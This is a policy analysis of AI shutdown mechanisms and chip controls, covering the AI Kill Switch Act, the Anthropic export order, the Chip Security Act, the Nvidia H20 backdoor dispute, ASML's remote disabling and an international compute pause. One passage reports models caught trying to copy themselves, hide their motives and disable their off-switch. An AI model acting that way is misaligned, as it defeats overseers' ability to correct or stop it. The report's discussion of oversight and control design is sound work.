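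On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning (training by reward) run continues. This is a sensible time to require it, because the company is keen to resume and so still has a reason to finish the paperwork. Once a run is under way, time spent on documents looks like a delay.

Restarting can also go wrong technically. In an incident unrelated to safety, OpenAI paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to its models, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several servers' worth of models out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. An operator that had halted thousands of jobs would therefore do better to clear the queue and restart the jobs in stages.

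### Copies the operator cannot stop

Developers often let cloud companies host their models. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, Amazon's cloud service also revoked access to them in all regions, according to the website AI Catalog. That worked because Amazon cooperated. A developer with five hosting partners needs all five to act, and the slowest determines how long the model stays available. Contracts could require partners to stop a model within a fixed time and to practise doing so.

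The AI Kill Switch Act also covers companies that operate a system incorporating someone else's model, if they meet the revenue threshold. Smaller hosts would be exempt, even if they ran the same model. The bill allows DHS to investigate abroad where the law permits, but stopping a model's copies in other countries would generally require a foreign company or government to cooperate.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own chips. A chip-level lock might still stop some of those chips, but the developer's halt system could not. The only reliable time to prevent uncontrolled copying is before publication. DHS would have to consider how developers make their weights available when revising its definitions, so it could bring publishers into the bill's scope, but they could not fulfil a duty to shut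 down copies held by thousands of strangers.

An AI system could also create copies deliberately. Semafor reports that developers have caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. A halt system therefore has to stop a model before it copies its weights elsewhere. OpenAI's offline training environment helps prevent such copying, but a model that serves customers has to be connected to them.

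### False alarms and wrongful orders

False alarms cost fairly little in research. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 jobs a day and one in 2,000 sets off a false top-priority alert. If staff cleared four of the five false alerts in time, they would pause one harmless job a day. Stopping a job on 1,000 chips for three hours wastes $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, much less than another break-in at an outside company would cost.

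Shutting down a service that customers rely on is far more disruptive. In July 2025 engineers made a faulty change to a control system that mainly handled low-priority jobs but also managed some live ones. The change disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). A central halt system that wrongly blocked every request could interrupt all of a company's products at once. That is a good reason to keep the research switch separate from the customer one, as OpenAI does, and to let the customer one fail less abruptly.

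The damage also depends on what the model was doing. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises business continuity as a concern, and the bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Switching customers to an earlier model would often be enough, provided they had already tested their software with it. An abrupt halt would then be necessary only if the earlier model had the same fault or the danger was immediate.

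A mistaken government order could last longer than a technical fault. The bill allows up to seven days between the order and DHS's decision on an appeal, and a court might take longer. A company that earned $10 billion a year from its model would lose about $190 million of revenue in a week, not counting its customers' losses, and the bill provides no compensation. Officials who expect to be blamed for any disaster might still order a shutdown on weak evidence.

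#### The order against Anthropic

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were now subject to export controls. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got round the model's safeguards. The government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

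The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer worldwide to make sure it complied. The company presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its older models stayed available, so customers could switch to those.

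According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The order was not public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. The government gave a security reason, and nothing in these accounts shows that it had a political one. But outsiders could not check the reason against the order or the evidence, and an administration could use the same method to punish a company for its politics or help a competitor.

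Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to determine that one of the four conditions had been met, tell Congress why, and defend the decision in court if the company challenged it. It is doubtful whether a claimed jailbreak would qualify, because a jailbreak need not involve deaths, damage or concealment, though DHS might argue that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. These safeguards would apply only to orders under the new law. The bill does not change export-control powers, so the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one in June.

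## The US Chip Security Act: a legal duty to verify location

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would allow exports of advanced AI chips only if there is some way to check that nobody has diverted them to countries such as China. Nvidia already requires many foreign cloud companies to use its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, as a condition of doing business, but it could drop that requirement at any time. The Act would also cover other companies' chips, and breaking it would violate US export law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the first version in May 2025. Later versions in the House doubled the time before the first checks and allowed several methods that need no signal from the chip.

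### Smuggling to China

Companies need a licence from BIS to export advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. BIS does not presume that it will approve an application, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users in the same country. A distributor in Malaysia that buys restricted chips legally still breaks US law if it sends them on to China without permission. However, the US government allows Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100, into China case by case, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

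The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 comes from a 2025 CNAS report and is the middle of a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Estimating the total requires starting from incomplete evidence, such as reported cases, and judging how much smuggling goes unreported. CAIS Action Fund values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. That is more than the roughly $30,000 a legal buyer might pay, which is plausible if smugglers charge a premium or the value includes servers.

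Court cases are better evidence of large-scale smuggling, though they can't establish the total amount. The US Justice Department has charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*.

In May 2025, shortly after Cotton introduced his bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties questioned him about smuggling. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive among the subjects. Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended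 up in China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). He also argued that China should be able to buy older generations of chips, to keep it dependent on US technology.

Huang's admission leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. A law requiring companies to account for their exported chips would produce better figures, even if few smugglers were caught.

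### How the bill changed

Senator Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (US Senate, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsors the bill in the House, offered another revision in June as an amendment to the defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

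| | Senate, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What counts | Location verification | Audits, signal delay and other checks | Audits, company declarations, signal delay and other checks |
| Duty to report | On credible information about diversion or tampering | Whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may impose one |
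| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

If smuggling continued at the 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips a year, smugglers would move about 71,000 chips in the 185 days between the old deadline and the new one. The checks would not have stopped all of these, so the delay would let through fewer than 71,000 additional chips. Commerce could also act before the deadlines.

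If the president signed Huizenga's June text on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be:

1. By 29 July 2027, Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, after consulting industry and outside experts.
2. By 27 September 2027, it publishes draft regulations.
3. By 31 December 2027, it issues the final rule and requires exported chips to have a mechanism.
4. By 31 December 2028, it completes its first study of stronger mechanisms, which it then repeats every year for three years.
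5. By the end of 2030, it may require the stronger mechanisms identified in that first study.

Nvidia could release two to four new generations of chips before the last of these dates. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman criticises this delay and suspects that industry lobbying caused it.

The June text puts the duty on companies that design or export the chips, and exempts manufacturers such as TSMC unless they also designed them. It also exempts chips in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only when someone next moved or sold them, and a smuggler is unlikely to install one.

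### Audits, declarations and signals

Huizenga's amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include physical checks as well as software, firmware and hardware. It names three examples:

- Auditors can visit the approved site periodically and count the chips.
- A company based in the United States, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable can periodically declare that all the chips are accounted for. A US company must keep continuous, secure control of them, including during repair and disposal.
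- A trusted landmark server can time the chip's replies to limit how far away it can be.

The declarations, which the bill calls "attestations", come from a company rather than a chip, so a US cloud company with a data centre in London could comply without its chips sending any signal. That is a reasonable concession, because prosecutors can reach the company's staff and assets in the United States. The same declaration from a newly founded distributor would provide very little assurance.

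The amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could, for example, accept declarations in London and demand both signal checks and audits in Kuala Lumpur. The amount of smuggling detected would therefore depend heavily on the regulations Commerce writes. A rule that accepted any single check from anyone would comply with much of the text but miss most shell companies.

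Accepting audits also answers trade associations' objection that many data centres could not comply because they are air-gapped. CAIS Action Fund replies that audits and declarations work without a network connection.

#### Inspections that smugglers can anticipate

Rehman's main criticism of the audits is that the bill calls them "periodic", which doesn't mean random or at short notice. A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits unannounced.

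Rehman worries that incriminating objects will leave the site before the auditors arrive. A company that has diverted chips instead has to find chips to show them. Suppose a distributor should have 1,000 chips but has sold 300 to a smuggler. If auditors always come in the first week of June, it can borrow 300 chips from another company for that week. If they might come on any day, it would have to keep 300 replacements all year, which would cost about as much as not selling the originals.

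The auditors would also need to verify each chip's identity. Borrowed chips could carry labels with the right serial numbers, but their keys would be different, so asking each chip to sign a nonce would expose the substitution. The bill allows Commerce to require both unannounced visits and signed replies, but doesn't oblige it to require either.

### What a company must report

Cotton's version would have required export licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The rule's weakness is that a company that never checks its chips would have little to report.

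The House committee's version deals with this by instead requiring a company to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, once the company has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. The company would therefore have to report a disconnected chip unless its owner could account for it some other way. This suits signal delay, which can only confirm that a chip is near a landmark.

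Huizenga's June amendment keeps this wording but makes the reporting duty an optional part of the final rule, which "may include" it. This could matter more than the longer deadline, because without the duty, Commerce may not learn about the failures that its own checks reveal. But the amendment separately lets Commerce verify the location and owner of any exported chip, and require companies throughout the supply chain to supply information for a central record of chips and their users.

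The two House texts are also narrower than Cotton's in that they concentrate on diversion to countries of concern, while his reporting rule covered a chip in any unapproved location or with any unapproved user. A sale from one company in Kuala Lumpur to another might not count as a failure under the House wording, even if the second company were preparing to ship the chip to China.

The reports are useful only if BIS has enough staff to review them. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten full-time staff to carry out the committee's version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. If location checks produced 1,000 innocent failures a day, as in the earlier example, those ten people would each have 100 cases to resolve every day, on top of writing regulations and processing licences. In practice, companies would have to rule out most of the innocent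 failures before filing reports, and BIS would have to trust them to do it properly.

### The clause on kill switches

The House versions contain a passage meant to reassure Nvidia and its customers. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down if it left an approved area.

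Nobody could use the Act's checks to disable a chip, so a chip that turned up in Shenzhen would keep running, as would one whose owner had unplugged it from the network. Commerce could investigate the company that bought the chip and refuse it further licences, which might prevent the next shipment.

Cotton's original text had no clause on kill switches. It required a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included ways to disable them. Huizenga's June amendment drops this part of the study and keeps the clause on kill switches. It adds that Commerce need not demand any location check that requires physical changes to the hardware. Early news reports on the December defence bill describe its tracking requirements without mentioning the clause.

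CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which goes further than the June wording. The clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require one. It doesn't stop Nvidia from building a kill switch voluntarily, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers as they are. Congress could also pass a separate law, such as the licensing bill Bill Foster is planning. The clause is still an obstacle to using this Act to require remote shutdown, because a company could cite it when challenging such a rule in court.

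### Industry objections and the replies

#### Whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups want location checks validated at global scale before the law requires them. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. It adds that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up.

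Nvidia's own statements and actions make it hard to defend the claim that location verification is infeasible. The company has said publicly that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and Foster says its representatives told him privately that it could implement the Act's measures. Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia has since required many foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which supports his account because a company is unlikely to impose a tool on its customers if it thinks the tool can't work.

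It is fairer to call signal checks untested, because nobody has published results for them on millions of chips in and around the countries where most smuggling takes place. This was a serious objection to Cotton's version, which required location verification within six months. It is a weaker objection to the House texts, because a company could use audits instead if signal checks proved unreliable. Those texts also limit the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

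#### New security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker might gain access to a machine through a mistake in the software that answers a landmark, because that software has to accept messages from outside. A mistake in compulsory software would affect every data centre that had installed it.

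Some critics compare the Act with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for US law enforcement to read messages. CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would use the authenticated channels that chips already use for remote attestation, would run separately from the owner's work and could not read any data. This answers the comparison well, because a signal check needs only a signature and a reply time. The check could still contain ordinary programming errors. The June amendment tells Commerce to consider new vulnerabilities when it studies stronger mechanisms and to prioritize reducing such risks.

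CAIS Action Fund is less convincing on government surveillance. It argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Commerce could choose to keep a record of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it, and demand the information needed to maintain it. A foreign intelligence service could use such a record to pick data centres to attack. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty on AI. Both uses depend on the same detailed information, so the record would need strong protection.

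#### Foreign customers

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues that tracking requirements could make US chip companies less competitive. A foreign buyer that dislikes being monitored by the US government, or fears that tracking is a first step towards a kill switch, might prefer a Chinese chip. Chinese chips perform worse for now, but the gap may shrink.

Supporters think location verification would increase exports. CAIS Action Fund argues that it would let the United States safely allow more sales to countries with a smuggling problem, instead of having to choose between blocking those sales and letting the smuggling continue. The bill requires Commerce to tell Congress about any recommendations it has for looser controls on chips with security mechanisms, but does not require it to loosen them. Buyers would therefore have to accept the monitoring first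 and might get easier access later.

The June amendment would also protect US companies by letting Commerce waive any of the requirements. Commerce could do so if the checks unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if Commerce's existing powers had not dealt with the spread of foreign chips that lack such checks. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver is a sensible response to competition from chips without the checks, but it also gives chip companies a reason to keep lobbying after the law has passed.

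The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of the Act's new private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, the threshold at which US law treats such costs as significant. That estimate covers only the cost of supplying information to Commerce. The office doesn't count the audits or location checks as a mandate, because exporters already need licences and the checks would be a condition of getting one.

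### In the defence bill for 2027

Few bills become law on their own, so supporters tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the US defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures, and China condemned the move, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

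Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including the chip measures in the defence bill. He backed them on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed five days later and was still a proposal without a bill number.

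The defense bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Techkoll identifies the Chip Security Act as one of the bill's three chip measures. The House could vote within days, but both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before any of the deadlines start. Techkoll also reports fears that leaders will tie the bill to a temporary budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

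Location checks cannot detect remote access to AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for such access. The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, so smugglers would still have a reason to supply them.

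## Switches held by a foreign supplier: the H20 dispute and ASML's machines

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. The regulator cited US plans to track exported chips as a reason for distrust; the Chip Security Act had been introduced in Congress less than three months earlier. Nvidia said the chips could not be tracked or shut down remotely, and no one has publicly shown that the H20 contains a hidden switch. The suspicion still mattered because a buyer has no practical way to rule one out. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is the largest buyer of machines that their Dutch manufacturer, ASML, can reportedly disable remotely.

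### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within US export limits. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article from a Chinese state-media account, puts the H20's computing power at about 20% of the H100's. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 but said in July that it would allow them again.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build back doors into chips, meaning hidden ways to control a device or extract data from it. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Days later, a White House plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". China summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*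 (2025) recounts.

What the regulator alleged depends on the translation. In Geopolitechs' version, American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature", which means only that Nvidia could build them in. In the version quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the experts had revealed that the chips already had both functions. Yuyuan Tantian points to Bill Foster, the congressman who wants compulsory licences, as someone who had called the technology feasible, which was a claim about what chipmakers could do.

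Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and no means of remote access or control. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

| | Alleged in China | Nvidia's answer | Publicly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The technology is mature, or already in the chips | No remote access for anyone | Prototypes have located H100s, from the same generation, using software on the server |
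| Remote shutdown | The technology is mature, or already in the chips | No kill switch | No switch found in the H20 |
| Spying | Foreign chips might collect data and send it back | No spyware | No spyware found in the H20 |

Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, which makes the tracking allegation look stronger. But a customer has to install that software, so it isn't a hidden function of the chip.

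In an article published on 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian described how a shutdown could work. A circuit in the H20's power-management module could cut the chip's power, or set an unstable voltage, after 500 hours of use. The start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to boot. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could carry a command that activates a dormant function. Yuyuan Tantian added that nearly all H20s go to China, so a switch in them would harm nobody else.

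These methods are all plausible, and the firmware check closely resembles Petrie's licensing design. The article also cites the 2024 CNAS report, which found that chips already on sale had many of the functions such controls would need. The article makes a good case that Nvidia could have built a switch, but it offers no evidence that Nvidia did so, such as a suspicious circuit, altered firmware or a chip that had stopped working.

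### Nvidia's case and the Clipper chip

Nvidia set out its objections on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable such systems, and that good security uses several layers so that no single fault compromises the whole system. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the owner controls them.

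The severity of this danger depends on the kind of switch. If chips stop when they receive a signed order, someone who steals the signing key could halt every chip the order reaches. If chips instead need a licence to keep running, the thief could use the key only to keep them running, so a saboteur would have to attack the licensing service. Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, so they would not affect medical scanners.

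Nvidia's chips already depend on a closely guarded key that signs their firmware. A thief could use the key to sign firmware that disables a chip, though someone would still have to install that firmware. A compulsory switch would add another such key, which a government might hold. Nvidia is right that this increases the risk, though some of the risk already exists.

The company's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) developed to encrypt phone calls and the US government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it, so neither could decrypt a call alone. During a call, the chip also sent a block of data from which investigators with both halves could recover the key to that conversation.

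In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could get around this by trying random blocks until one passed the receiving chip's checksum, which was only 16 bits long. This took about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average, and the user could then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't read. Few people wanted the chip anyway, and the project ended within three years.

Blaze's attack on Clipper let users escape government control, much as the owner of an AI chip might defeat a licence check. It didn't let criminals listen to anyone, although Nvidia describes Clipper's flaws as openings for "malicious parties". Clipper is therefore better evidence that such controls can fail than that outsiders will take them over. It also supports Nvidia's commercial point, since a known back door made buyers distrust the product.

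Yuyuan Tantian also claims that the US government learned from Clipper to install back doors without discussing them in public. The article gives no evidence for this, but the suspicion has some basis. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding surveillance devices.

### Whether publishing the switch would help

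Supporters of chip controls can reply that licence checks like CNAS's and Petrie's would not be secret. Buyers would accept them as a condition of sale, and outside experts could examine the design. Because owners would know about the switch, they could prepare for a breakdown by holding spare licences.

This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but mistakes remain a risk. Nvidia mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in ordinary processors that went unnoticed for years. Experts could also miss a flaw in a published licence check. Clipper is another awkward precedent for the supporters, because buyers refused it even though the US government had announced its back door and divided the keys. The government did, however, keep the encryption method secret.

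A buyer's consent to an off switch means less when one supplier's product is far ahead of the rest, because a company that needs Nvidia's chips to compete might accept a switch it dislikes. A US cloud company would have some protection, since it could challenge a wrongful shutdown in court. A Chinese company could hardly expect a US court to overrule the US government on a matter of national security.

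Publishing the licensing scheme might make matters worse for the Chinese government, because it would confirm the suspicion that the United States could stop data centres in China. An audit could establish that the switch responds only to the right key, but it couldn't prevent whoever holds the key from using it in a trade dispute. Shared control of the keys might solve that problem, but the United States could then no longer stop the chips on its own.

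### Why Nvidia could not prove its denial

To give *People's Daily* its proof, Nvidia could hand over the firmware's source code and let Chinese laboratories take H20s apart. The laboratories would have to find any hidden circuit among tens of billions of transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks, for example, would occupy only one two-millionth of an H100. Running the chip wouldn't settle the question either, because a timer set for 500 hours would go undetected in any shorter test, and one set for 5,000 hours would go undetected in a test of almost seven months.

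Inspecting the firmware would rule out a switch only in the version inspected. A cautious owner could refuse all later updates and disconnect the data centre from outside networks, which would block any remote shutdown command. But the owner would miss security fixes and new features, and a timer already in the chip could still shut it down. Even after a perfect inspection, buyers would worry about the next generation of chips, because Congress could require a switch in them.

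Nobody can settle whether a foreign supplier holds such a switch, so a government risks little by accusing one. It could make the accusation to help its own chipmakers without believing it. China had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism increased sharply after US cabinet members called the chip outdated and said that selling it could limit the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The regulator may still have been sincere, since a real security concern would also favour domestic chips.

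A company and its government can also weigh the same risk differently. If Nvidia's chips do twice as much computing per dollar as Chinese chips, a company that cares only about total output should buy them unless it thinks an immediate shutdown is more than 50% likely. The government has more to lose, because a switch could stop every Nvidia chip in the country at once, probably during a crisis.

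### China's purchases since the summons

The summons itself carried no penalty, and a company could then have been fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The regulator opened a review of Micron, a US maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them.

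In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5% of that estimate. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the missing orders. The summons probably contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of official pressure to buy Chinese chips and the H20's modest performance.

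By November 2025 the Chinese government had gone beyond one suspect chip and told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, and AI data-centre projects have attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Nvidia said its share of China's AI chip market was zero, down from 95% in 2022, although US export controls account for much of that fall.

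Chinese manufacturers couldn't easily fill the gap. Some of their chips rivalled some of Nvidia's, but developers were reluctant to give up Nvidia's software. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was also short of capacity because of US sanctions on chipmaking equipment.

After a summit in late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and Washington eventually approved ten companies. This time China limited the imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

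Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. This division would make sense for a government worried about a foreign supplier switching off its chips, because losing the chips that run finished models interrupts services people are using, while losing training chips delays a project. It could equally reflect that Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

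Chinese companies seem much less worried about a remote shutdown. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Shortages explain the increase, but buyers who expected a remote shutdown probably wouldn't pay that much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

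Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement came a day after new US export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The halt shows that a foreign supplier can cut off a Chinese buyer's future chips even if the chips it has already sold contain no off switch.

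Few other countries can respond by making their own AI chips. Most would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and they could suspect Chinese chips of having the same hidden functions.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the smallest circuits on chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut these machines down remotely. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The capability is well reported but not officially confirmed, and no one has described using it on a working factory.

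The purpose was to prevent China from using the machines if it invaded Taiwan, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. US officials had raised this danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When the Dutch government asked ASML about this danger, the company assured officials that it could disable the machines. The Netherlands also ran simulations of an invasion.

TSMC's reasons for accepting this dependence can only be inferred, but it had little choice of supplier. The machines also need regular servicing and updates, and ASML can reportedly trigger the shutdown through these. The machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a buyer who refused a remote switch would still depend on ASML. Some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves, and ASML says it cannot see their proprietary data.

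TSMC may have welcomed the switch. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. The prospect of capturing unusable factories might help to deter an invader. ASML also has a strong commercial reason not to disable machines wrongly, since TSMC is its biggest EUV customer and each machine costs more than €200 million.

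An invader could probably block a shutdown order by disconnecting the machines from outside networks, but without parts and expertise the machines would eventually stop working. The need for servicing also makes them hard to divert. In June 2026, when US officials worried that EUV technology might have reached China, ASML replied that the machines weigh 180 tonnes and need continuing maintenance by its own staff, according to Techzine.

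Nvidia has much less control over a chip it has sold than ASML has over its machines. An H200 can run for years without a visit from the company, and a smuggler can carry one in a suitcase. To get comparable control, a supplier would have to add a lock deliberately, and the buyer would know that the lock had no other purpose. TSMC could accept ASML's switch because it was meant for use against an invader, but a US switch in chips sold to China would be meant for use against the buyer.

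## An international pause enforced through chips

An international pause on AI development would give several governments joint control of the off-switch, so that no supplier or rival could use it alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a paper from the AI Safety Camp research programme, calls this a "pause button" and sets out how chips could enforce it. Much of the technology is still missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concluded that governments could not yet check each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

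### How the pause button would work

The pause would apply to training runs above an agreed amount of computation. The proposal mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling, which experts would lower whenever a model matched the previous best results with less computation. Limiting the size of clusters would not be enough by itself, because a cluster at the limit the proposal mentions, 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s), would reach the 10²⁵ ceiling in three days at 40% of its capacity.

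Under the proposal, a chip would go through these steps:

1. The factory reports its output to an international registry and gives each chip a cryptographic identity.
2. The registry records every sale and move, along with the chip's declared use. Customs officers can seize undeclared chips, and inspectors compare the records with what they find in data centres.
3. The chip runs on an offline licence for a set amount of computation, much as in Petrie's firmware design.
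4. When the chip has used its allowance, the owner applies for another. In normal times approval can be automatic.
5. To impose a pause, the licensing authority stops renewing licences, and the chips halt or slow down severely as their allowances run out.

The authority could also refuse a single owner, for instance after a chip had moved to a prohibited country.

Because these licences only count computation, refusing every renewal would shut down chatbots and medical software along with the forbidden training. If the authority kept granting small allowances to keep those services running, a developer could combine the allowances of many chips for one large training run. The proposal suggests limits on cluster size or central licence servers to detect this. A more selective pause would need something like FlexHEG, the sealed monitoring processor.

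The proposal rates the readiness of its technical parts as follows:

| Mechanism | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licences in firmware | Within a year | Low resistance to tampering |
| Limits on links between chips | Under a year | Training methods that need less communication |
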